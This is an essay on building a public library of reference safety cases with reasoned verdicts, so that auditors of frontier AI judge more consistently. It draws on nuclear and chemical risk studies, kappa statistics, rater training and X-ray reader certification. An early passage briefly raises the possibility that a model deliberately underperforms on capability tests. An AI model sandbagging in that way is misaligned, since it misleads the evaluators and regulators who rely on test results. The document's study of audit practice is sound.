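# Shared reference cases for judging AI safety arguments

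## Safety cases, hazard analyses and the judgement of adequacy

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Nuclear operators and aircraft makers have written them for decades, and developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to draft them too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process. The developer writes the case, an internal or outside reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator decides whether to build, release or license the system.

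Suppose a developer argues that a small, cheap model cannot give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, because it did badly on a set of laboratory-planning tests. Two competent auditors review the argument. One accepts it because the tests were hard, the people who ran them knew the subject, and the model fell well short. The other rejects it because nothing in the case shows that the testers drew out everything the model can do, or that the model was not deliberately underperforming. Both can defend their verdicts at length, but neither can point to an earlier case of the same type, with a verdict the field accepts, to show that the other has applied the wrong standard. No public library of such AI cases appears to exist.

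Duball reported in September 2026, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, that six large AI companies had signed a plan based on independent audits and internal controls. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that by December the companies had agreed to hire external auditors before the end of the year, though the pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

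One remedy would be a public library of worked safety cases and hazard analyses, each with a reasoned verdict. Such a library might make the decisions of auditors and regulators more consistent, more accurate, or both. Greater consistency would not guarantee greater accuracy, because reviewers who all learn from the same bad example will make the same mistake.

Safety cases are decades old. Britain passed its first Nuclear Installations Act and set up its nuclear inspectorate after the 1957 fire in a plutonium-production reactor at Windscale, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal arrival of the safety case to 1965, the year of the consolidating *Nuclear Installations Act*. *Regulatory reform*, a short history by the consultancy Risktec, puts its wider adoption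 after the chemical accidents at Flixborough and Seveso. Interest in safety cases for frontier AI grew sharply in 2024, when the British government's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda.

Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that little empirical work shows they are, and that critics say they give false assurance.

### One small argument, from claim to evidence

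A claim is a statement put forward as true, evidence is the facts that bear on it, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the two. *Safety cases*, the June 2026 guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives the example of a claim that reactor fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of fission products, in normal running and in anticipated faults. The evidence could be a calculation, a test result or an operating record, but it doesn't establish the claim without an argument for why that evidence applies to this fuel in this reactor.

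A safety case therefore also differs from a folder of test reports or a checklist of good practices. Buhl and colleagues make this point by presuming that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces the reader otherwise. The case must also state its scope, since an argument that is convincing for one setting may not hold in another.

A whole chain is easier to follow on a simpler machine. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from a British association of safety engineers called the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), contains part of an argument about an imaginary insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Before defending it, the writer must define "adequately safe" and "routine use" and specify which diabetic patients will wear the pump, and where. The writer then proposes to take the credible hazards one at a time and show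 that each is under control.

That step needs a hazard analysis, which is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, along with their causes and consequences. In the standard vocabulary, which Feakins and colleagues use, a hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

SCSC's extract doesn't name the pump's hazards, but overdose could be one of them. Below the top claim, there might then be a claim that the risk of overdose is acceptably low, and below that, a claim that no single fault can make the pump exceed a safe hourly dose. The evidence could be a report of tests in which engineers broke each of the pump's components in turn and measured the dose it delivered. Other branches would deal with underdosing, infection and any other hazards on the list. If nobody thought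 of a patient wearing the pump in the bath, the pump could still be dangerous even if every claim on the page were true.

Goal Structuring Notation represents such an argument as a tree, with claims in rectangles, the reasoning between them in parallelograms, and references to evidence in circles. Solid-headed arrows run from each claim to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows lead to context and assumptions, such as the definition of routine use. SCSC states that using the notation does not establish that an argument is true.

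A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the inference that connects them. Some defeaters contradict the claim directly, as when a safety case includes the claim that a pump has never given an overdose and an incident report shows that it has. Others undermine the inference even though the facts are true. In SCSC's example, a car is travelling at 80 miles an hour, from which one concludes that the driver is breaking the speed limit. That conclusion no longer follows once one learns that the car is on a private road.

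One good defeater of the pump argument is that patients might alter the device, in which case the design documents would no longer describe the pump they wear. The reply in SCSC's example is that patients are generally responsible, that no one has reported tampering, and that the pump's own checks would reveal it "with a high probability".

A reviewer could fairly accept that as good enough. Another could object that there would also be no reports if nobody collected them, and that "high" might mean 90 per cent or 99.99. Further rounds of doubt and reply would help, up to a point. But safety arguments make their conclusions probable rather than certain, so in theory a critic can always find another defeater. SCSC advises reviewers to use judgement about when to stop, and two reviewers can stop at different points without either having made a mistake that the other can identify.

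### Templates, patterns, worked examples and reference cases

Engineers already share safety arguments in several forms, and the words for them blur together. Applied to the pump, the differences look like this:

| | What it is | For the insulin pump | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument pattern | A reusable fragment that links a type of claim to the sub-claims and evidence it needs | "List the hazards, then show that each is under control" | No |
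| Template | A nearly complete safety case for one kind of system, with gaps for the details | A full case for insulin pumps, blank where the dose limits and test results go | No |
| Worked example | A method or argument carried through on one concrete system, real or invented | The finished argument for one particular pump | No |
| Reference case | A worked safety case or hazard analysis published with a reasoned verdict | The finished argument, plus a finding that the reply about tampering fails, and why | Yes |

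People in the field use these terms more loosely than the table does. In Goal Structuring Notation, "template" has a narrower meaning: an argument with slots that are filled from a table of data. The same few boxes can then serve for every hazard that an aircraft's brake software might contribute to, from running off the runway to a fire in overheated brakes. That meaning is recent. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) lists templates among the additions. The AI Security Institute uses "template" more broadly, for rough arguments that a developer can fill in for a particular system. It also uses "sketch" for a best guess at how to argue about one particular system, which is close to a worked example.

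An earlier applicant's use of a pattern is weak evidence that a new applicant has filled it in well. SCSC accepts that a pattern may be abstracted from an argument that once succeeded, and asks whoever publishes one to record when it applies, what mistakes people make with it, and who has used it. But the abstraction leaves out the details of the original argument, which may be what persuaded the regulator.

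All of this mostly helps the writer. A template can make a weak case as well laid out as a strong one, which arguably makes the reviewer's job harder. A reference case helps the reviewer, who can reach a verdict on a known argument and then compare it with the verdict key, meaning the published verdict and its reasons. The reasons matter at least as much as the verdict. Suppose two auditors both reject the pump, one because the tampering reply is weak and the other because they distrust any test the manufacturer ran. They are likely to disagree on the next case, even though their verdicts match on this one.

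In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues write for the AI Security Institute that nobody yet knows how to make robust arguments that frontier systems are safe, so nobody can yet write a full and correct case. Their open problems include how to word the top claim and how to quantify confidence in an argument. A library limited to exemplary cases would therefore start out empty. But a case judged inadequate, with the reasons given, is also a reference case, and it may well be more useful for training reviewers.

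### What "adequate" can mean

A case is adequate when it is good enough, by a stated standard, to justify the decision that rests on it. British nuclear site licences legally require an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. ONR says such a case should be accurate, usable, complete, evidential, robust, integrated, balanced, forward-thinking and implementable. It prescribes no notation, and tells inspectors to concentrate on whether logical argument and evidence demonstrate safety. To support consistent inspection, ONR also publishes a guide to the licence condition on safety documents, but describes the guide as neither exhaustive nor mandatory. Most licence conditions set a goal and leave the specifics to the operator.

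A reviewer who calls a safety case adequate may mean that the reasoning holds, that the evidence suffices, or that the remaining risk is tolerable. These judgements are separate, because sound reasoning from sufficient evidence might establish that the pump will kill one user in a thousand every year, which would be an intolerable risk.

Logicians call an argument valid when its conclusion cannot be false if its premises are true, and safety arguments almost never reach that standard. Reviewers therefore have to judge whether the premises, if true, support the conclusion strongly enough. Software can catch some failures of reasoning, such as a circular argument or a claim with no support. It is much harder to write a rule for assessing a claim about version two of a program that rests on tests of version one. Someone who understands the program has to decide whether the change is trivial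 or fatal to the argument.

Specialists do not always agree even about the form of a safety case. Feakins and colleagues fault a published AI case for resting the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly on evidence, with no argument in between. Yet SCSC's standard permits an arrow straight from a claim to a piece of evidence. Feakins and colleagues could reply that the step needs an explanation however the diagram is drawn, and that seems right. The reviewer would still have to judge how much explanation a given step needs, since rules for drawing the diagram don't determine that.

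SCSC gives reasons why it would not be enough to demand more evidence, for example through a checklist that calls for two independent tests, each passed with a margin to spare. Both tests may start from the same flawed model of the system, so the second adds almost nothing. A narrow pass on deliberately pessimistic assumptions can also be more persuasive than a comfortable pass on optimistic ones, so the size of the margin means little until one knows how the engineers arrived at it.

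Reviewers also differ over what sort of evidence a safety case should contain, and for AI this may be the deepest source of disagreement. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases rely on tests run around the time of release. In aerospace, they argue, an engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests are one step among many. An auditor with that training will look for a record of how the developer chose the training data and what it changed when a concern arose. An auditor who has spent years testing finished models may not notice if that record is missing, so the two could disagree about whether the safety case is complete even if they agree about every test in it.

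The last judgement is about the risk that remains, and it starts with deciding which harms to count. AI developers mostly focus on catastrophes. Given this focus, Feakins and colleagues ask whether a familiar hazard such as goal misspecification, where a system pursues an objective that differs from what its designers wanted, becomes a hazardous event only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage. They also ask who decides this.

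Even with a numerical limit on risk, a reviewer must still judge an argument. Purely as an illustration, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least a thousand deaths. This limit is clear, but no record of use could show directly that a model released last month falls below it, so the reviewer has to weigh an argument that the probability is that small. If the possible harm is human extinction, the calculation fails because, as Feakins and colleagues note, the severity looks infinite and even a negligible probability seems too high.

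British safety law uses a different test. The operator must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which in practice means until the effort of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the gain. This test works better for hazards that nobody can remove entirely, but it depends on someone judging what counts as "grossly". In the usual practice that Feakins and colleagues describe, whoever owns the risk decides whether to accept what remains. For an AI model, that would presumably be the developer, which has the most to gain from accepting it.

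A safety case can meet every formal requirement and still be inadequate in substance. In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan with fourteen people on board, and Charles Haddon-Cave's review found serious faults in the aircraft's safety case. ONR reprints the review's list of common failings for its inspectors. Some safety cases set out to show that an aircraft was safe instead of identifying what could make it unsafe, and auditors tended to check the process but not the substance. A checklist would have caught few of these faults, since an item such as "audit completed" would have been marked as met.

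The verdict key for a reference case needs separate entries for the reasoning, the evidence and the remaining risk, because two reviewers who both write "inadequate" may have found different problems.

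## How far analysts and reviewers disagree about the same system

Auditors would have little use for a library of reference cases if competent people nearly always reached the same conclusion about the same system. Some of the most detailed measurements of how far they differ come from studies of chemical plants and industrial machinery, but these mostly cover analysts, who produce risk estimates, rather than reviewers, who judge safety arguments. An analyst decides what could go wrong, picks failure data and models, and calculates how likely and how harmful each accident would be. A reviewer decides whether the reasons in somebody else's finished argument are good enough. Two analysts' estimates can differ by a factor of a hundred even when both did defensible work. Reviewers who accept the same number can still disagree about whether the argument supports it.

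### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Between May 1998 and April 2001, seven European teams each analysed the risks of the same ammonia store in a project called ASSURANCE. The teams were experienced, and included Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the risk consultancy Det Norske Veritas and the Dutch research organisation TNO. In *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (2002), Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues compared the results on behalf of the two institutes that coordinated the project.

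The plant was real, although the coordinators disguised it and invented its surroundings. It had one refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes of ammonia at −33°C and ten pressurised tanks of 100 tonnes each, fed by ship, truck and pipeline. The main danger to neighbours was a drifting cloud of toxic ammonia. All the teams received the same documents, visited the site once and sent their remaining questions through the coordinators. They identified hazards, then calculated frequencies and consequences, and finally repeated selected calculations with all teams using the same inputs.

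The coordinators worked in stages because of a problem in a similar European exercise, run between 1988 and 1990. Its eleven teams produced very different results, but according to Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000), in *ASSURANCE*, its organisers could not analyse the sources of the differences in enough detail.

The teams identified hazards fairly well. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues report in *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses* that no two teams used exactly the same method, yet all found the accidents that mattered most. Each team also listed some accidents that others had left out, so the teams agreed on eleven reference scenarios for everyone to assess.

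Six of the seven teams then put a yearly frequency on each accident. For a break or disconnection at the arm that unloads ammonia trucks, the lowest estimate was about once in seven million years and the highest about once in 270 years. Each figure in this table is the highest estimate divided by the lowest:

| Accident | First round | With common inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch refrigerated pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
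| Rupture of a 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
| Break or disconnection at the ship's unloading arm | 1,400 | 615 |
| Break or disconnection at the truck's unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a ship's tank | 250 | 250 |
| Rupture of a pressurised storage tank | 26 | 33 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Much of the disagreement about pipes came from different assumptions about the plant. One team counted 10 metres of the 10-inch pipe, while others counted 800 or 900. One assumed the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed it was always in use. When all the teams used 10 metres and the same hours, their estimates nearly converged. In an ordinary risk analysis, a phone call to the plant might have settled these points, and Lauridsen and colleagues accept that the teams' limited contact with plant staff may have widened the spread of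 estimates.

The estimates for the unloading arms and tanks were harder to reconcile. After the recalculation, estimates for the ship's arm still differed 615-fold, and the gap for the truck's tank had grown because one team's estimate rose more than 600-fold. Lauridsen and colleagues, who report these figures, nonetheless describe the remaining spread as basically one to two orders of magnitude (a factor of ten to a hundred), with the truck's unloading arm as the exception.

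With only six teams, one outlier can produce most of such a ratio. For the truck's arm, the outlying team divided the accident into four possible causes. Published failure data existed for only one of them, so the analysts guessed the figures for the other three, and those guesses made up most of the total. The other teams' estimates differ by a factor of 40. The outlying team's analysis wasn't necessarily worse, since it tried to count causes that the published data left out.

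Two teams took a failure frequency for the refrigerated tank from the same source but still arrived at figures 50 times apart, because they disagreed about which number was relevant. A library of reference cases could have the same problem if reviewers agree about the contents of a reference case but not about whether it resembles the case they are reviewing.

### From estimates to decisions

The teams usually disagreed less about consequences than about frequencies, but their disagreement about consequences had a more visible effect. Planners deciding how close people may live to a plant can use the distance at which an ammonia cloud would still kill about one person in a hundred. For the rupture of a pressurised tank in calm, stable weather, one team estimated that distance at 570 metres and another at 3,800 metres.

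For a ruptured ship's tank, the distances ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. When liquid ammonia spills on water, some dissolves and some evaporates into the cloud. The science was unsettled on how much evaporates, and the teams' figures ranged from 8 to 60 per cent.

Other differences came from the wording. Some teams took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that the whole contents escaped at once. Others took it to mean that the inner steel tank broke while the concrete wall around it held the liquid, and one team took it to mean a hole in 40 per cent of the roof. Lauridsen and colleagues rate the scenario's definition as the most important source of uncertainty in the calculation, ahead of the failure data and the physics. This is partly encouraging because people can fix a definition much faster than they can learn how ammonia behaves on a river.

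Planners in some countries use risk instead of distance alone. They draw a line around the plant where someone who stayed outdoors all year would have, say, a one-in-a-million chance of being killed by an accident at the plant. That was the Dutch limit for new installations. Five teams produced comparable lines, with average radii from 820 to 1,676 metres. If each area is treated as a circle, a house 1,200 metres away would have been inside the line for two teams and outside it for three.

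Large numerical differences do not always change the verdict. The teams also estimated how many people would be affected by an accident with a yearly frequency of one in 100,000. Their answers ranged from 20 to 2,000, but the Dutch criterion allowed only 10, so every team that made the calculation put the plant over the limit. This was an easy case because the coordinators had deliberately invented an unrealistically dense population near the plant. Analysts whose estimates differ a hundredfold can still disagree about a house close to the limit.

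*Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods*, by Ham, Marangon and colleagues, describes a later exercise with a more worrying split. Nine organisations assessed an imaginary hydrogen filling station, and two of them sorted accidents on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity with a red zone for serious risks and a green zone for acceptable ones. A group at the University of Pisa put more than 20 scenarios in the red zone, while the engineering firm GexCon put all of its scenarios in the green zone, which meant that, by its assessment, the station needed no further safety measures.

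The two groups had marked the axes of their grids differently, so the same accident could be red on one and green on the other. Ham and colleagues rightly warn against reading too much into the contrast. But an official who saw only the colours could not have known that the axes differed, and would have received opposite advice about the same station.

### Agreement about which accidents are likeliest

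Analysts agreed more closely on rankings than on the numbers behind them. Lauridsen and colleagues report that the six teams that calculated frequencies in the first round of ASSURANCE were nearly unanimous about which accidents were most and least likely, and that all six agreed the rupture of a truck's tank was the least likely. The ranking reflects only likelihood, not how many people an accident might kill.

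The agreement looks somewhat weaker in the individual estimates. Four of the six teams ranked the ship's unloading arm first, and the other two each ranked a pipe first. After the recalculation, the team that had raised its figure for the truck's tank ranked that accident well above the bottom of its list. Still, the teams would have given a regulator more consistent advice on where to send an inspector than on the figures themselves.

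The seventh team used a deterministic method, without calculating probabilities. It counted how many independent failures would have to coincide to cause an accident. An accident that needed only one failure went in the most probable class, and one that needed more than three went in the least probable. The team therefore ranked an accident involving the truck's tank among the most likely and one involving the ship's unloading arm among the least likely, almost the reverse of the other teams' ranking.

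Lauridsen and colleagues explain the conflict by noting that the seventh team counted barriers without considering how strong they were. A plant with one very reliable valve may be safer than one with three poor valves. The criticism seems fair, but the deterministic team could reply that the probabilities had errors of a factor of a thousand, and that counting barriers at least doesn't depend on them. People trained in one school can agree closely with one another and still disagree with a competent person from another, so a panel drawn entirely from one school would make a field look more settled than it is.

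### Whether shared methods narrow the spread

A Dutch comparison gives some reason to think that common guidance helps. Ale, Golbach and colleagues (2002), in *Benchmark risk analysis models*, compared five combinations of method and software available in the Netherlands, using one imaginary plant. They asked the participants to follow the "coloured books", a series of Dutch manuals. The software company Gexcon lists a Yellow Book for calculating the physical effects of a release, a Green Book for the damage to people and objects, and a Purple Book of guidelines for quantified risk analysis.

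The results mostly fell within a factor of ten of each other, which Ale and colleagues call a tremendous improvement on earlier exercises. They found that participants mostly used the same frequencies and consequences for events listed in the books, but differed more where the method was less well established.

Comparing these results with the thousandfold gaps in ASSURANCE can't show that the books improved agreement, because the two exercises used different plants and compared different outputs. The ASSURANCE teams also came from six countries with different national traditions, whereas the Dutch tools all came from one national market, so their users may have thought alike before they read the books. And every participant in the Dutch exercise departed from the books somewhere, because the software required it, the instructions were impractical or the participant preferred another method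 on principle.

The difference within the Dutch exercise is better evidence, because the same participants assessed both events that the manuals covered well and events that they didn't. It could still mislead, since manual writers give the clearest instructions for accidents that engineers already understand, and engineers might agree about those accidents without a manual. A proper test would have similar teams assess the same plant and give the manuals to only half of them.

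The recalculation in ASSURANCE comes a little closer to such a test, because the same teams answered twice. They nearly agreed about the 10-inch pipe as a direct result of using common inputs. This agreement did not show that any of them was right. The common inputs were also mostly facts about the plant, and agreement on the figures for tanks and unloading arms improved much less or got worse.

Ale and colleagues doubted that results could get much closer unless the law required analysts to follow the books. The Netherlands has since moved in that direction. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, describes prescribed calculation methods, each with a software program and a manual. Prescribing the methods should make results more alike, but it would also spread any mistake in the prescribed program to every plant in the country.

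### Measuring agreement between two auditors

Ratios work for frequencies but not for verdicts such as "accept" and "reject". The simplest measure there is percentage agreement, the share of cases on which two people give the same answer. Suppose auditors A and B each review the same 100 safety cases, without consulting each other:

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 60 | 15 | 75 |
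| A rejects | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The auditors agree on 60 acceptances and 15 rejections, or 75 per cent of cases. Because both accept most cases, they would often agree even if neither had read them. If A accepted 75 per cent at random and B accepted 70 per cent at random, both would accept 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5 per cent of cases and both would reject 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5 per cent, so they would agree on 60 per cent by chance alone.

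Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was available beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375

Kappa is 1 when two people always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that. A and B agree 15 percentage points more often than chance predicts, out of a possible 40, so their kappa is about 0.38. In the 25 cases where they differ, the outcome for the developer would depend on which auditor reviewed the case.

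Correcting for chance matters most when nearly everything passes. If both auditors accept 90 of the 100 cases and each rejects five that the other accepts, they agree 90 per cent of the time but never on a rejection. Chance agreement is 90.5 per cent, so kappa is slightly below zero. Publishing only the 90 per cent figure would be badly misleading, because the auditors' job is to catch unsafe systems.

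Kappa depends on the mix of good and bad cases as well as on the auditors, so a figure from one set of cases may not carry over to another. It also counts auditors as agreeing when they reach the same verdict for opposite reasons. It does not measure accuracy, and two auditors who make the same mistakes can score 1. Someone has to compare their answers with a trustworthy key to detect those mistakes.

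### People who read the same case

A test on machinery comes closer to a reviewer's work, because everyone read the same description and chose from the same short list of answers. In *From risks to requirements*, Malm, Venho-Ahonen and colleagues (2015) gave nine short cases about mobile work machines to 19 assessors, some of them small groups, and nine cases about a robot cell to another 17. The cases already described the hazards, and the assessors rated how severe the harm would be, how often people were exposed and how easily they could avoid it. A spreadsheet then turned the ratings into a required level of safety.

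One standard's scale for the required level runs from "a", the least demanding, to "e", and assessors can also choose no requirement. For a lifting platform whose boom sinks slowly, the answers covered everything from no requirement to "e". Seven assessors chose "a", and only two chose "c", the answer in the published standard from which the researchers took the case.

Across the nine machine cases, about a quarter of the answers matched the published examples exactly, though Malm and colleagues note that the average answer was usually close to the published one. They also stress that the examples are not binding and that a proper risk assessment might justify another level. The assessors typically spent about 40 minutes on all nine cases and had little information beyond a paragraph and a picture. They might have agreed more closely with more time and a full description.

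The wording of the cases may have mattered a good deal. Assessors matched the published answer more often on machine cases that scored higher on a readability formula, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation for robot cases was weaker, at 0.69. Malm and colleagues conclude that readability strongly influences whether an analyst reaches the right level. That conclusion is too strong, because each set had only nine cases and the study didn't test the same case in plainer words. But it fits the trouble over "catastrophic rupture" in ASSURANCE, and some apparent disagreements about risk may arise because people interpret the same sentence differently.

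These assessors were still rating hazards, not deciding whether an argument held together. *Four perspectives on safety analysis*, apparently the work later writers cite as Stålhane and Malm (2014), compares four Nordic companies' analyses of one system, and the same is true of those analysts. The companies often used different methods. Where they used the same one, they applied it differently and to different parts of the system, and they described the same safety problem in different terms.

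Stålhane and Myklebust (2023), in *The many faces of safety cases*, warn that companies that analyse a system differently will find different critical events, write different safety cases and perhaps win different levels of acceptance. The warning is plausible, but they did not measure how often this happens. Their own evidence comes from interviews with 35 experts from 17 companies and organisations, and none of the experts could say how to settle on one way of dividing a claim into sub-claims. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports an experiment on whether the notation influences the structure of a safety argument. That is a different question from whether two readers reach the same verdict.

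These studies offer very little direct evidence about reviewers. None gives an agreement rate for people who judge the same safety case, or for people who grade the safety frameworks in which AI developers set out how they will manage severe risks. It would be wrong to apply the thousandfold gaps from ASSURANCE to either group. Reviewers of the same finished document don't have to choose a pipe length, which removes a large source of disagreement, but they do have to notice that the author chose 10 metres and decide whether it matters. A useful study would have several people judge the same document separately and record their verdicts and reasons before any discussion, since a single grade agreed by a panel doesn't show how much its members disagreed.

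Ale and colleagues did not expect the officials who receive risk analyses to detect departures from the coloured books, or to insist consistently that analysts follow the books. If this prediction was right, two Dutch officials could have approved the same faulty analyses for years and recorded 100 per cent agreement.

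## How shared examples train and test a judge

Officials who all approve the same faulty analyses can't learn of the mistake from one another. They need to practice on cases whose faults someone else has already established. Calibration is largely this kind of practice, used to bring different judges' verdicts into line with a common standard and then to check that they stay there.

### One round of calibration

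An auditor reads the finished argument for the insulin pump without its verdict. She writes down what she thinks of the reasoning, the evidence and the remaining risk, and why. She does this before seeing the verdict because almost any flaw looks obvious once someone has pointed it out, and she would otherwise believe that she would have found it herself.

Then she opens the key. Suppose she accepted the pump, but the key lists it as inadequate because the manufacturer relied on the absence of tampering reports without showing that anyone collected such reports. She now knows that her verdict was wrong and which step she got wrong.

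Next she discusses the case with other auditors who have judged it, to find out where their readings differed. She may have skipped the passage, understood its wording differently, or noticed the gap and thought it too small to matter. If she skipped the passage, she needs to change how she reads. If the wording was ambiguous, the case needs fixing. If she thought the gap was too small to matter, her standard differs from the one in the answer key, and hers may be right.

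After that she judges new cases, since a second look at the pump would mostly test her memory. Some should contain the same fault in a new setting, such as an argument that a chatbot is harmless because no user has complained. In others, the absence of reports should be good evidence, because someone looked for problems and found none. Without the second kind, she may learn to reject any argument that mentions missing reports.

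The last step is another test some months later, again on new cases, because an auditor who did well right after training may have drifted back to her old standard.

### Perfect agreement and missed flaws

Suppose 80 of 100 safety cases are sound and 20 are flawed. Two auditors both accept all 80 sound cases and the same 10 flawed ones. They agree on every case, so their kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, is 1. But they miss half of the flawed cases, and one in nine of the systems they approve has a flawed safety case.

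Now suppose that two other auditors, Ann and Ben, also accept all the sound cases, but each misses five flawed ones, with no overlap between the two sets. They agree on 90 cases, and their kappa is about 0.61. Each is more accurate than either member of the pair who always agreed. If a regulator rechecked every case that Ann or Ben rejected, it would catch all 20 flaws. A training course that made Ann and Ben judge like the other pair would raise their kappa to 1 and double the number of flaws each missed.

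It helps to separate two kinds of error. Bias is error in one direction, as when every auditor is too lenient. Noise is scatter. Suppose auditors rate from 0 to 100 how well an argument supports its claim, and the correct rating is 50. A lenient panel answers 68, 70 and 72, while a scattered panel answers 30, 50 and 70. The average squared error splits exactly into the two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

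For the lenient panel this is 20² + 2.7, or about 403. For the scattered panel it is 0² + 266.7, or about 267. The scattered panel is therefore more accurate on this measure, although judging by agreement alone would favor the lenient one. In this example, averaging the three answers removes the scattered panel's error completely but leaves the lenient panel's bias of 20 unchanged. The lenient auditors already agree, so talking to each other wouldn't help, and they need an answer key from outside the panel.

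A regulator could reasonably prefer auditors with a bias towards strictness over auditors with none, because approving a dangerous system usually does more harm than sending a sound argument back for more work. But it should choose that bias deliberately, and it can't do so until it has measured the bias its auditors already have.

### Training people to rate performance

Much of the experimental evidence on training judges comes from performance appraisal, where managers rate employees. Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, sorted the training into four types. Rater error training warns people about habits such as leniency and the halo effect, in which one good impression lifts every rating. Performance dimension training teaches the categories on the rating form, and behavioural observation training teaches people to notice and record what employees do.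 Frame-of-reference training gives everyone a shared standard, typically by having them rate sample performances and then showing them experts' ratings and the reasons for those ratings.

Frame-of-reference training is the closest of these to a library of reference cases. Bernardin and Buckley proposed it in 1981 as an alternative to rater error training, which had reduced the errors it warned about but had almost no effect on accuracy. This can happen because a manager who has been too generous can correct her leniency by marking everyone down, including people who deserved high marks. Similarly, a regulator that only told its auditors to be tougher might get more rejections without making their judgments more accurate.

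There is fairly strong evidence that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, pooled more than four times as many studies as the 1994 review and concluded that the method works. A later experiment tested which components of the training mattered. Repeated practice ratings made people more accurate, and feedback on those ratings strengthened the effect. The explanatory content increased agreement between raters but did not further improve their accuracy. If the same holds for safety cases, a library that makes people answer first would help more than one they only read.

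The same may not hold for safety cases, though. Rating a colleague's sales call takes minutes and requires little technical knowledge, whereas a safety case can run to hundreds of pages, and the flaw may be something the author left out. The experiments show that people can learn a standard from examples, but not how many examples an auditor would need to learn to spot a missing hazard.

### Standard X-rays for dust disease

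Physicians who check chest X-rays for dust disease have used something close to a reference library for decades. Pneumoconiosis is lung disease caused by inhaling coal, silica or asbestos dust, and it often appears on the film as scattered small spots. The International Labour Organization (ILO) publishes a classification made up of guidelines and two sets of standard images, according to *ILO Classification for B Readers* from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). A reader compares the worker's film with the standard images and assigns it a category from 0 (no sign of the disease) to 3 (dense spots).

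The reader also records their second choice. A mark of 1/0 means the reader put the film in category 1 after seriously considering 0, and 0/1 means the reverse. Auditors could easily do the same by writing "inadequate, but nearly adequate". This would distinguish two auditors who narrowly disagree from two who disagree completely.

Standard images were not enough to make readings consistent. *The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health B Reader Certification Program* (Halldin, Hale and colleagues, 2019) describes how two physicians read each film after the United States began screening coal miners in 1970, with a third deciding if they disagreed. The readings still varied so much that NIOSH commissioned an examination, which it first gave in 1976. Physicians who pass are called B Readers.

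To prepare, candidates can study 80 X-rays with answer keys. In the examination, they classify 125 X-rays in six hours, and their answers are compared with those of an expert panel. Of the 100 points, 20 are for agreeing with the panel about whether each X-ray shows small spots. Another 10 depend on whether the candidate systematically sees more or less disease than the panel, and 30 on how widely the candidate's differences from the panel vary. NIOSH therefore marks bias and noise separately and gives noise three times the weight. The remaining 40 points are for other abnormalities, and the pass mark is 50.

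From 1987 to 2018, the examination's average pass rate was 40.4 per cent for first certification and 82.6 per cent for recertification. Candidates who failed raised about twice as many false alarms as those who passed, but both groups missed about the same share of disease, roughly 7 per cent, so the examination mostly screens out people who see disease that isn't there. An examination for safety auditors that followed the same pattern would screen out the wrong people, because auditors who miss real flaws do the most harm.

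Certified readers seem to differ from others. NIOSH had readings of 79,185 films from the miners' programme by both a B Reader and a physician with a lesser qualification, usually a short course. The less qualified physicians reported signs of pneumoconiosis in 7.3 per cent of the films and the B Readers in 3.4 per cent, with a kappa of only 0.24. When the programme later relied on a small pool of B Readers working from digital images, kappa rose to 0.58. The examination can't explain all of the improvement, because those readers also had far more practice and the images had changed.

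Even experienced readers with the standard images beside them disagree about early pneumoconiosis. In *Inter-Reader Variability in the Classification of Pneumoconiosis* (Moyo, Chuturgoon and colleagues, 2026), three specialists, one of them a B Reader, read 576 films of Zimbabwean gold miners. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.52 on whether a film showed signs of the disease, but between 0.09 and 0.22 on category 1, the mildest. Part of the disagreement was probably bias, since one reader put 95 films in category 1 and another put 78 of those same films in category 0. A library of safety cases would likewise need plenty of borderline cases, because auditors will probably agree about the terrible ones without help.

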